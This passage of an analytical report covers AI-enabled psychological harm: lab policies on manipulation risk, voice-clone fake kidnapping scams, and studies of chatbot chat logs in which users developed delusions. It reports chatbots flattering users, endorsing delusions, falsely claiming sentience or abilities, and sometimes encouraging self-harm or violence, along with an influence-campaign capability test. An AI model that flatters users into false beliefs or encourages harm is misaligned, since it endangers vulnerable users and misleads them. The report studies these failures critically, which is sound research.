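OpenAI's position has changed more. In December 2023, OpenAI listed persuasion among four categories of risk to track in its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks. It removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would address it through the Model Spec (its description of how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Some critics objected to the removal (Fortune, 2025).

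OpenAI (2026) addressed manipulation again in a second document, published in May to explain how it meets new legal requirements. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, as Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, counts harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories must always consider. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly covers all four. It describes three tiers of danger for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

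That argument is somewhat convincing for influence campaigns, which involve many accounts and leave traces. It is weaker for an attack on one person, who may be harmed before anyone reviews the conversation. OpenAI's approach may also change again. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework.

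Anthropic also has two separate documents, the Frontier Compliance Framework and the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The December 2025 announcement of the framework did not list manipulation as a risk, but a later description by Anthropic does, and it mentions a tiered system for evaluating models. The recent changes to the policy's thresholds listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concern automated AI research and biological and chemical weapons.

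Anthropic also tests whether a model can run an influence campaign by itself. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of one such test, reports that the company judged Mythos Preview more capable than its earlier models but still dependent on people for most steps. The fully trained version refused the task from the start.

All of this work is mainly concerned with influence over large numbers of people. Google's level requires harm on a severe scale, and OpenAI's examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. A model that was poor at swinging elections but could reliably drive one engineer to a breakdown might not reach either company's threshold.

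## Fake distress calls with cloned voices

Unlike the persuasion researchers, who took care not to frighten anyone, criminals who imitate a relative in trouble want to cause fear, because a terrified parent pays quickly. The victim of a distress call hears what seems to be a family member who has had an accident, been jailed or been kidnapped. The FBI calls the crime virtual kidnapping when the supposed hostage is free and unaware of the call. The criminals want money, but they get it by impairing the victim's state of mind, so these calls are psychological attacks. They are also the closest thing to evidence that synthetic speech can cause panic.

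### Deborah Del Mastro's five hours

*Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI* (Quigley, 2026) describes a call that Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered from an unknown number one morning in May 2026. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, Sarah, because Sarah had seen something she wasn't supposed to. Del Mastro then heard what she took to be Sarah in a panic, saying that she loved her mother and was sorry and scared. The voice broke off after a few words.

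Del Mastro obeyed the man for five hours. He barked orders, asked whether anyone was with her and forbade her to speak. NBC Palm Springs' *FBI Warns of Surging AI Voice Cloning Scams* (2026) reports that he demanded $20,000. She wired $5,400 to Mexico, and he said she would find her daughter Sarah at a grocery store. Sarah was not there, but she answered from work when Del Mastro called her phone. The police were still investigating in late May, and Del Mastro did not expect to get the money back.

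She does not seem to have been an easy victim. She told *Good Morning America* that she is a Navy veteran and usually very good in a crisis, but that she "totally, totally believed" the man (Leib, 2026, *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*). Unlike many people who developed delusions while using chatbots, she had no reported mental health condition, and a few seconds of sound were enough to convince her.

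It is not known whether Del Mastro had a clinical panic attack. She used the phrase "panic attack" for what she heard in her daughter's voice. In interviews, she described her own terror and obedience but not symptoms such as palpitations. Either way, the call incapacitated her, since she could do nothing else that day until she reached her daughter.

### Why the calls work

People recognise a parent or child on the telephone from a word or two and ask for no further proof of identity. Once Del Mastro had accepted the voice, she had a reason to believe the rest of the story, even though a cartel's interest in her daughter might have seemed odd on another day.

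The threat then made it reasonable to obey. Sarah might die if she wrongly doubted the man, whereas wrongly believing him would lose her some money. A parent who gave the story one chance in a hundred of being true might still pay $5,400. Her reasoning may have been sound, given what she believed. The weak point was that she had no chance to test the belief with a one-minute call to Sarah, because the man kept her busy and cut off from other people.

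An earlier case in Arizona ended much sooner because the victim had company. Jennifer DeStefano was at a dance studio when she heard what she believed was her daughter Brie sobbing, and a man then demanded $1 million. The Blaze reports that other mothers at the studio called the police and DeStefano's husband, and quickly found out that Brie was safe on a ski trip. Unlike DeStefano, these women had not just heard what sounded like their own child crying, and their phones were not in use.

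Criminals also use time pressure in versions of the crime that involve no voice. The FBI's December 2025 warning, *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims*, describes criminals who text a family an altered photograph of the supposed hostage. These photographs often contain mistakes, such as a missing scar or tattoo, so some criminals send them as disappearing messages that leave the family little time to look closely.

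One experiment has come close to reproducing such calls. In *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers cloned the voice of one person in each of seven pairs of relatives or friends. The other person received a simulated scam call in that voice, which seemed to come from the first person's number. The participants found a known voice combined with a trusted number highly persuasive, and they thought it would work best with a family emergency. Fourteen people are too few to estimate a success rate, but the researchers knew that the voices were clones, whereas in most criminal cases nobody can be sure of this.

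### Can people hear the difference?

Earlier tests showed that people often mistake cloned voices for real ones. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) had 1,768 people judge whether clips were real or fake in an online game, and compared the results with those of a similar game from 2021. Players spotted 71.2% of the fakes, only slightly fewer than the 72.9% in the earlier game. They spotted only 61.3% of the fakes made with commercial services, which anyone can easily use.

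The larger change was in accuracy on real recordings, which fell from 72.7% to 64.1% because players had become more likely to call a human voice fake. Outside the game, a father who has learned to distrust crying voices might hang up on a daughter who really has had an accident.

The figures need careful interpretation because the game showed players the more convincing fakes more often and the two rounds used different clips. Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend with age, but their age chart stops at 49, so it is weak evidence about the grandparents whom many of these criminals call.

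People also rely on poor clues. Participants in *Can You Tell It's AI?* took pauses, filler words and emotion as signs of a human speaker, but the synthetic clips had these too. People were often fairly confident when they were wrong. The clips used generic voices, though, and a mother knows her own child's voice far better than a stranger's.

It is unclear how much knowing the speaker's voice helps people detect a clone. Lavan and colleagues note that people have detailed and robust memories of the voices of partners and friends, so a clone that fools strangers may not fool someone close to the speaker. But *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites a study in which participants heard a clone of a professor they knew and judged it correctly only 37% of the time, though people probably know a close relative's voice better than a professor's.

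Synthetic voices may also convey emotion less well. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A barrier or a booster?*, found that Mandarin speakers recognised emotions faster and more accurately in human voices than in AI ones. In a calm conversation, a close relative would probably notice something wrong with many clones. But in a distress call, the relative can attribute the strange voice to the supposed emergency, such as a kidnapping.

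### Was it a clone at all?

The same point makes it hard to prove that a criminal used AI. Fake kidnappings are much older than voice cloning, an FBI agent told CNN, according to CafeMom's *Someone Cloned My Daughter’s Voice & Claimed They Kidnapped Her*. Before cloning, callers used someone who could cry convincingly, and frightened parents believed they were hearing their child. Some of the voices that victims now describe as perfect copies may also be strangers crying.

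News reports differ on whether the criminals used AI, even when they cover the same call. Quigley states as fact that they used it to imitate Sarah, whereas in Leib's headline the AI is only "suspected". A Florida woman lost $15,000 in July 2025 to a caller who sounded like her daughter. The entry on her case in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Voice Cloning Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000* (2025), draws on one news report that called the use of AI likely and another that treated it as certain. Victims rarely have a recording that an expert could examine. A parent's certainty about the voice is good evidence that the call was convincing, but it doesn't reliably show how the criminals made it.

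### What the FBI's figures count

The best figures on scale come from the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It covers 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses. For the first time, the FBI separately counted complaints that mentioned AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million.

| Complaints that mentioned AI | Number | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
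| All types | 22,364 | $893.3 million |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | $1.4 million |

The FBI counts distress calls under confidence and romance fraud. It puts losses from these calls at just over $5 million, about 0.6% of the AI-related total, but doesn't give the number of complaints. If they were all among the 626 complaints in that category, there were at most a few hundred. Some fake kidnappings may instead be counted as extortion. Most of the money Americans reported losing to AI-related fraud went into fake investments, where victims are more likely to feel hopeful than terrified.

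The number of fake distress calls is certainly higher than the number of complaints. AARP, an American organisation for older people, says that victims often do not report fraud, but does not estimate how often. Shame is one likely reason, and people who hang up within seconds may think there is nothing to report.

The AI label is a second source of error. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the FBI applied it only when the person complaining mentioned AI. This surely undercounts investment fraud that used AI, because victims have no way of knowing that a chatbot wrote the messages. For distress calls, the count could be too low or too high, because some people will not think of AI and others who have seen the news will blame it for an actor's voice.

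Financial losses are a poor measure of panic. DeStefano paid nothing, so her call would add nothing to the total, but CafeMom's writer thought the fear would stay with her forever, which is a journalist's opinion rather than a diagnosis. Nobody seems to have followed a group of victims to find out how many still slept badly a month later or stopped answering the phone.

Some evidence suggests that fraud in general can do grave psychological damage. PPC Land reports that an FBI operation to warn victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud referred 38 of them to a specialist for suicide intervention. Those people had often lost money over months, and some discovered that a trusted contact had never existed. With a fake distress call, the victim learns that the feared emergency never happened, which may help them recover. But the call may also leave them feeling that they can no longer trust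 what they hear.

### What voice adds to text

A voice can convey identity and emotion, and it can set the pace of a conversation. Someone who receives a threatening text message can reread it or show it to a neighbour, but a caller expects an immediate answer. Measuring how much this matters would require sending some parents a written threat and playing others the same threat in their child's voice, which no ethics board would allow. Experiments have instead tested voices used to sell products or argue about politics.

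*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 36 young Chinese adults listened to a synthetic female voice speaking Mandarin in different tones. In one task, participants chose between pieces of information, including a false one that the researchers wanted them to pick. They picked it 27.2% of the time when the voice was neutral and 81.8% of the time when it was emotional. In a shopping task, the share of choices going to a particular product rose from 2.9% to 35.3% with an authoritative voice, and to 61.7% with an exaggerated version of that voice.

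In the shopping tasks, emotional and friendly voices often worked better at moderate strength than when exaggerated. An urgent voice raised people's intention to buy slightly, from 3.50 to 3.74 on a seven-point scale, but a very urgent one lowered it to 3.24. When participants were judging factual information, urgency reduced their trust. One participant said the urgency motivated them at first but made them resist when it became too intense.

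Participants disliked a tone that did not suit the occasion, and a shop assistant has no good reason to sound desperate. A hostage does, so the study does not show that distress calls fail by being too dramatic. The study is also small, its participants were 22 or 23 years old on average, and they had nothing to lose by choosing wrongly. The jump from 27.2% to 81.8% suggests that tone can matter a great deal in some settings, but it is not a good measure of how much tone usually matters.

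Larger studies have mostly examined other questions. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, AI agents with the same instructions but either a male or a female voice spoke by phone with 4,300 people and tried to change their political views. The voices were equally persuasive overall, though female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with stereotypes about women. No participants received the arguments in writing, so the experiment cannot show whether hearing them by phone made them more persuasive.

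*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested both spoken and typed conversations with an AI. The 24 people who talked aloud changed their views more than a control group who discussed something unrelated, and so did those who typed. But the people in the audio group could also read a transcript on the screen, so the study didn't isolate the effect of speech.

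*Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025) provides the clearest direct comparison of voice and text. According to the paper, earlier comparisons had given mixed results, possibly because some of the synthetic voices were poor. In its experiment, 212 people received a camera recommendation from a conversational agent. A voice that stressed the right words, given what the listener already knew, gave people a better opinion of the brand than text did. People found that voice more human and felt that it was speaking to them personally.

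Familiarity may also make a cloned voice more convincing. A researcher told Nautilus that AI voices somewhat like the listener's own were more persuasive in consumer experiments, but that customers might react badly if they learned companies were deliberately using such voices.

For ordinary persuasion, then, speech seems to work better than text when it is done well, but nobody has shown that the advantage is large. A distress call can cause panic without any argument, because the listener is frightened by recognising the voice. A typed message from an unknown number that said "Mom, I'm so scared" would be much easier to doubt.

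### Voice chatbots and dependence

Voice could also harm people slowly, by making them attached to a chatbot. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. Voice users at first appeared less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially those with the neutral voice. In all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to spend less time with other people.

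The trial assigned participants to voice or text at random, but they chose how long to talk. It is therefore decent evidence that voice is not in itself worse than text for most users, but weak evidence that long use makes people lonely, since lonely people may talk more. It has little bearing on panic, because a cloned voice exploits an attachment the victim formed over a lifetime, whereas a chatbot has to build one through repeated use.

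### Checking who is calling

The surest defence is to contact the supposed victim on a number the family already has. The FBI advises people always to try this before they consider paying, and it ended Del Mastro's ordeal. But the relative may not answer because they are asleep or skiing, and the person who needs to make the call may be too frightened to think of it. A bystander can make the call for them, as the mothers in Arizona did. Del Mastro's family now share their locations through their phones, so they can check where a relative is even when nobody picks up.

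The FBI and many other advisers recommend a code word that only the family knows. The participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw it as the only immediate defense against such calls. A code word is free and does not depend on anyone being able to hear that a voice is fake. But someone has to remember to ask for it, and Del Mastro heard the voice for only a few seconds. A relative in real trouble might also forget the word, so a wrong answer is a reason to check further rather than hang up for good.

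Both checks depend on slowing down. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) passes on the FBI's advice to pause before handing over money or personal information. Erin West, who founded the anti-scam group Operation Shamrock, told Quigley that people should treat anxiety combined with a demand to move money immediately as a sign of fraud. This advice is sound but hardest to follow when it is needed, which is a good reason to agree on a routine beforehand, as families do for fires.

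Telephone companies have limited means of stopping these calls. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2025) points out that the number shown on the screen is trivial to fake. American carriers now attach a digital signature to many calls to certify that the caller has the right to use that number. This makes it harder to fake a daughter's number, but it does not stop criminals from calling from their own numbers, and Del Mastro's call came from a number she did not recognise. The 2025 study also tested spoken warnings before suspicious calls on 36 blind and 36 sighted people, and found that users do heed them. However, a network can give such a warning only if something about the call has already raised suspicion.

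If few calls contain cloned voices, even accurate software for detecting synthetic speech will raise mostly false alarms. The detector that Müller and Choong used was right 94.5% of the time, far more often than their human players. If it did equally well on real telephone calls and one call in 10,000 contained a clone, it would raise about 580 false alarms for every clone it caught, and people would soon learn to ignore it. Detectors also tend to do worse on speech from systems that were not in their training data.

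Nearly all of these defences depend on the caller wanting something. A demand for money gives the victim a warning sign and the police a trail to follow. An attacker who wanted only to terrify an engineer would make no demand, and the engineer would be frightened before anyone could check the call. The attacker would not have to be human either, since *Can You Tell It's AI?* cites controlled experiments in which automated callers got people to reveal sensitive information.

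Such an attack would still not work for long. Del Mastro lost five hours and DeStefano lost a few minutes, because a single phone call could disprove what each of them feared. A family targeted a second time would have learned to check. To incapacitate someone for weeks, an attacker would need to create a fear that no call could dispel, such as the suspicion that friends and colleagues are lying.

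## Delusional spirals in real chat logs

A delusional spiral is a conversation in which a user and a chatbot strengthen each other's false beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) retells the story of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family. As far as anyone knows, nobody intended to harm him. The Human Line Project, a non-profit organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, has documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals.

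### What the logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot. The researchers obtained many of the logs through the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest of which has 5,067 messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

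The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message. They could not read everything, so they had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, score every message from 0 to 10 on the codes that applied to it. A high score counted as a match. To check the results, members of the team labelled 560 messages, and the model agreed with the majority of these labellers 77.9% of the time.

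The model flagged 116 messages that the human raters rejected and missed only 8 that they accepted, so the true rates are probably lower than the published ones. The size of the error varies by code, as the last column below shows.

| Behaviour | Share of messages (average across users) | Sampled flags that human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
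| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot claims abilities it lacks | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it has feelings or consciousness | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The figure for claims of feelings or consciousness is therefore fairly reliable, but the one for grand significance could be much too high. Chatbots also praise people in ordinary conversations, such as those about planning a holiday, and the study had no comparison group to show how unusual the behaviour in these logs was.

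All 19 users treated the chatbot as if it were conscious, and 15 of them expressed romantic interest in it at least five times. After the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same stage. It was more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Such messages may keep people talking, but people who want long conversations may also be more likely to become romantic.

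### Replies to suicidal and violent thoughts

Two team members checked by hand every user message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm and 82 about hurting other people. Moore and colleagues then looked at what the chatbot wrote in the next few messages.

After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings 66.2% of the time and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases. It did worse with violence, which it discouraged 16.7% of the time and encouraged 33.3%. One sentence in the paper gives 17% as the rate of encouraging violence, probably a mix-up with the rate of discouraging it.

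These percentages are rough. Human raters confirmed only three of ten sampled messages that the model had flagged as facilitating violence, and the same proportion for self-harm. The messages also came from very few people. Only three users sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones. The results show that these failures happened in real conversations, but they are weak evidence of how often other users would encounter them.

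### How agreement passes for evidence

Suppose that a woman suspects a colleague of secretly reading her e-mails, and that she thinks there is a 5% chance of it. She describes some odd remarks he has made, and a chatbot agrees that they are suspicious. She assumes that the chatbot would be twice as likely to agree if her suspicion were true as if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief, then tells her to double the odds:

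new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if true ÷ chance of agreement if false)

A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. After five agreements, the odds have doubled five times and are 32 to 19, or about 63%. Another five would take her to 98%.

Her arithmetic is correct, but her assumption may be badly wrong. If the chatbot would have agreed with her whether or not she was right, the fraction in the formula is 1, and she should still be at 5% after a hundred agreements. She also treated the five agreements as independent evidence, although one model produced them all while reading the same conversation, including its own earlier replies. If the first agreement justified doubling the odds and the other four merely followed from it, she should have ended at about 10%.

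As she grows more confident, she writes with more certainty and stops mentioning innocent explanations, and the chatbot bases its next reply on those messages. A friend might interrupt this by pointing out that the colleague sits next to her and can see her screen. Someone who is isolated, or awake at four in the morning, has nobody to point this out.

Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model of this loop. In each of 100 rounds, a simulated user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one of them, and the user updates their belief by Bayes' rule. An impartial chatbot picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, even if it has to make it up. The user starts out giving each answer a 50% chance and believes the chatbot is impartial.

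Simulated users hardly ever became 99% sure of the wrong answer when the chatbot was impartial. This happened significantly more often when just one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became sure of the wrong answer and half of the right one, depending on which they had voiced first. The chatbot was not designed to persuade users of either answer.

The researchers tested two remedies in the model. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still present true statements selectively. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, especially when it flattered them often enough for them to notice. Even with both remedies, a sycophantic chatbot misled more users than an impartial one did. Users who had been warned were misled more by a sycophantic chatbot restricted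 to true statements than by one that made false statements, because selective truth is harder to detect.

The paper's title calls the reasoner "ideal", but the unwarned user reasons perfectly from a false premise, that the chatbot is impartial. In the model, a warning removes most of the danger. The warned user has a correct picture of how the chatbot might behave, and probability theory then limits how often they can be badly misled. Averaged over all the levels of sycophancy they think possible, a warned user who starts at 50% can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations.

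Real people are less careful. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but continued to spiral. Chandra and colleagues also point out that even a very small rate of spiraling would affect many people when a billion use chatbots.

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) looked for the same loop in text. They had a language model imitate Reddit users who often posted in forums about paranoia, hallucinations and similar experiences, and let each imitation talk to a chatbot for 34 turns. Delusion-related language increased steadily in these imitations, but stayed level or fell in imitations of people who posted about cooking or engineering. This is suggestive, but both sides were language models, so no human belief changed. Some of the forums were also about excessive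 daydreaming or feeling detached from oneself, which are not delusions.

### Newer models in the same conversations

Several of the same researchers used the chat logs to test other models. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) selected 589 excerpts, mostly about 20 messages long, from 18 of the users' conversations. After each user message, they gave 16 models the excerpt up to that point and asked them to write the next reply. GPT-5.1 judged the replies. In earlier checks, it had agreed with human raters 79.8% of the time, about as often as the Gemini model that coded the full logs.

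In the original logs, 86.2% of the chatbot's replies in the relevant stretches were delusion-linked, meaning that they endorsed a delusion, claimed sentience or nonexistent abilities, or talked of awakening and emerging consciousness. The figure for GPT-5.4 was 15.6%. About half of that 70-point gap has nothing to do with newer models, because GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, scored 50.3% when the researchers ran it again.

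The main reason is probably that the team chose stretches where the chatbot had behaved badly. A model's replies vary between attempts, so a second attempt at its worst moments will usually be milder. The rerun also lacked the system prompt and stored memories that ChatGPT may have used in the original conversations. If those made the original replies worse, the test makes all the models look safer than the products people use. Either way, the fairer comparison is between 50.3% and 15.6%, and that difference is still a large improvement.

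The models differ widely on particular behaviours:

| Replies from | Endorse a delusion | Claim or imply sentience | Discourage self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logs | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |

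GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion outright. Its 15.6% comes largely from talk of awakening and consciousness, which is less alarming than telling someone that their neighbours are spying on them.

Newer and larger models did not always do better, however. GPT-4o did considerably worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 32.3% on delusion-linked replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than its smaller sibling, Flash-Lite. Letting a model reason before it answered made little difference. In its reasoning text, one Qwen model often justified its replies by treating the conversation as role-play or creative writing, but the user may not see it that way. One person in the logs started out writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a living version of one of the characters.

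### Long conversations

GPT-5.4 was less safe when given more of the conversation. In stretches where a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, it failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies. This rose to 41.1% when the researchers also gave it the preceding 350 messages. Some of these replies answered messages about other things, so even a perfectly safe model would not necessarily score zero. The longer test was also limited to conversations with 350 earlier messages, which may have been harder cases. Still, the increase is large enough to be worrying.

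One possible explanation is that the model imitates bad replies already in its context. *DelusionEval* tested this by controlling for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Each additional 100 messages still raised delusion-linked replies by about 4 percentage points and expressions of romance or friendship by about 6, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy or on replies that facilitated harm. Length therefore seems to be a risk in itself, for reasons that are not yet clear, and a company that tests its chatbot only with single messages or short exchanges would miss it.

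### Do chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse?

Unlike these logs, a chat log from a case at the University of California, San Francisco, comes with a diagnosis. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, "Ms. A", who had never been psychotic or manic. She had depression, anxiety and ADHD, for which she took a stimulant, and she had just lost a lot of sleep while on call.

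Ms. A asked GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself. The chatbot at first warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But as she kept questioning it through a second sleepless night, it listed traces of him online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and assured her she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced she could communicate with him. She recovered on antipsychotic medication and went home after a week.

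Three months later she became psychotic again. She had stopped the antipsychotic, gone back to the stimulant and slept little while travelling. She was also using ChatGPT heavily again. By then it ran on GPT-5, which she found much harder to manipulate, and it did little to encourage her delusions this time.

The two episodes support different sides of the dispute. The chat log shows that the chatbot helped build the delusion before the first episode. The second episode suggests that Ms. A could become psychotic with little encouragement from a chatbot if she slept too little and took a stimulant. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in her care, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* column that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

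In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the health records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, according to the notes. This is surely an undercount, because a case could appear only if the clinician or patient had brought up chatbots and someone had written it down.

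Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 psychotic patients whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use. Even so, chatbots seem to have mostly harmed people who were already becoming ill. Twenty-five of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off new ones in a previously healthy person in only 3. In 6 others, the AI was mainly the subject of the delusion.

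The timing is weaker evidence. Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, though that period covered only a little over half of the study. GPT-4o's sycophancy may explain this, but by then more people were using chatbots and more doctors had heard of the problem.

The review *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That is right if establishing this requires comparing similar people with and without chatbots, which nobody has done. Most of the literature is not designed to measure the effect. Of the seven articles on AI psychosis in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, six were conceptual and the other tested chatbots on simulated users.

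The logs show chatbots repeatedly telling deluded people that their delusions were true. If a relative had done this, a psychiatrist would reasonably suspect that it had made matters worse. Confirming a delusion can also interfere with treatment. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drugs had triggered his illness, so a chatbot can do harm without being the original cause.

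The scoping review suggests that even without sycophancy, a chatbot that is always available may raise the risk of psychosis by disturbing sleep and drawing people away from others. On present evidence, chatbots probably worsen and shape psychosis in some vulnerable people. They may occasionally start it in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Grandiose and persecutory delusions

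Most of the beliefs in these cases were not paranoid. Paranoia involves persecutory delusions, whereas grandiose delusions concern a person's own powers, importance or discoveries. In Moore and colleagues' summaries of their 19 users, nine had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and four believed that they had supernatural powers. Only three felt that someone was watching them. The chatbot persuaded another user that they were in danger for discovering something that others wanted to suppress.

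Flattery may explain part of this imbalance, since a person who hears that their idea is brilliant can easily come to believe that they are a genius. How the researchers found participants probably explains some of it too, because a person who still thinks that someone is spying on them is unlikely to send a university thousands of private messages. Health records would avoid that problem, but Bergson and colleagues do not report how many of their patients had persecutory delusions.

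Another review, *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, argues that persecutory beliefs fit recommendation algorithms more naturally than chatbots. A feed that seems to match what you were just thinking about feels like surveillance. Because a chatbot replies when you talk to it, it more readily encourages the belief that it has a mind and special messages for you.

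Even so, delusions of grandeur can lead to delusions of persecution, because users who believe they have made a world-changing discovery have a reason to think powerful people want to stop them. In at least two of the four cases involving beliefs about surveillance or danger, the user also believed in a special power or discovery. The user with the worst outcome in the logs also had persecutory beliefs. They believed that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide against it and that someone was watching them. They wanted to kill OpenAI employees, and they died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

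A chatbot can also be sycophantic by agreeing that a user's fear is justified. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on possible mechanisms, says a simulation by Dohnány and colleagues showed how a sycophantic chatbot and a paranoid user can reinforce each other. This loop could in principle worsen paranoia, but there are few documented cases.

Unlike grandiosity, paranoia may also weaken the loop, because the user can start to suspect the chatbot. During her second episode, Ms. A believed that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. Someone who thinks this has less reason to believe what the chatbot tells them. An engineer who opposes an AI system would already have some of that distrust.

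### What weakens a spiral

Changing the model is the best-supported remedy. GPT-5.4's results show that a developer can greatly reduce delusion-linked replies, even in conversations that have already gone wrong. Moore and colleagues sensibly recommend that general-purpose chatbots not claim to be sentient or express love or friendship for users, although nobody has tested whether this would prevent delusions. Shimgekar and colleagues found that delusion-related language rose much less when the chatbot adapted its replies to how much of that language the simulated user was producing. Making chatbots more accurate would help too, but the mathematical model suggests that it would not be enough while they still select facts to please users.

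Starting a new chat removes the earlier messages that seem to make replies worse, unless the product carries memories over between chats. Some users also undo this benefit. One participant asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into conversation after conversation.

A longer break may help more, because it also gives the person time to sleep and see other people. Pierre and colleagues suggest restoring sleep and "digital detoxes" as prevention, but say researchers still need to test them. Ms. A's recovery doesn't show whether the break helped, because she also received medication in the hospital.

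Models differ greatly in whether they advise a user with escalating delusions to take a break from the chatbot. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with the same 30 messages, sent one a day, from a fictional user who was isolated, short of sleep and increasingly suspicious of technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified a possible mental health problem on day 3 and advised the user to step away from the chatbot on 28 of the 30 days. GPT-4o first identified a possible problem on day 22. Both versions of GPT-5.1 did so earlier than GPT-4o but never advised the user to step away, and four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never identified a problem.

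The earliest warning may not be the best. Sterna and colleagues call Haiku's response premature. A real person told on the third day that they may be ill could switch to a more agreeable chatbot. The fictional user followed the script whatever the models wrote, so the study cannot show which approach works.

Teaching people how chatbots work seems to offer limited protection, since Ms. A already understood the technology well when she became ill. In a letter responding to her case, *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*, Jutla objects to this remedy altogether.

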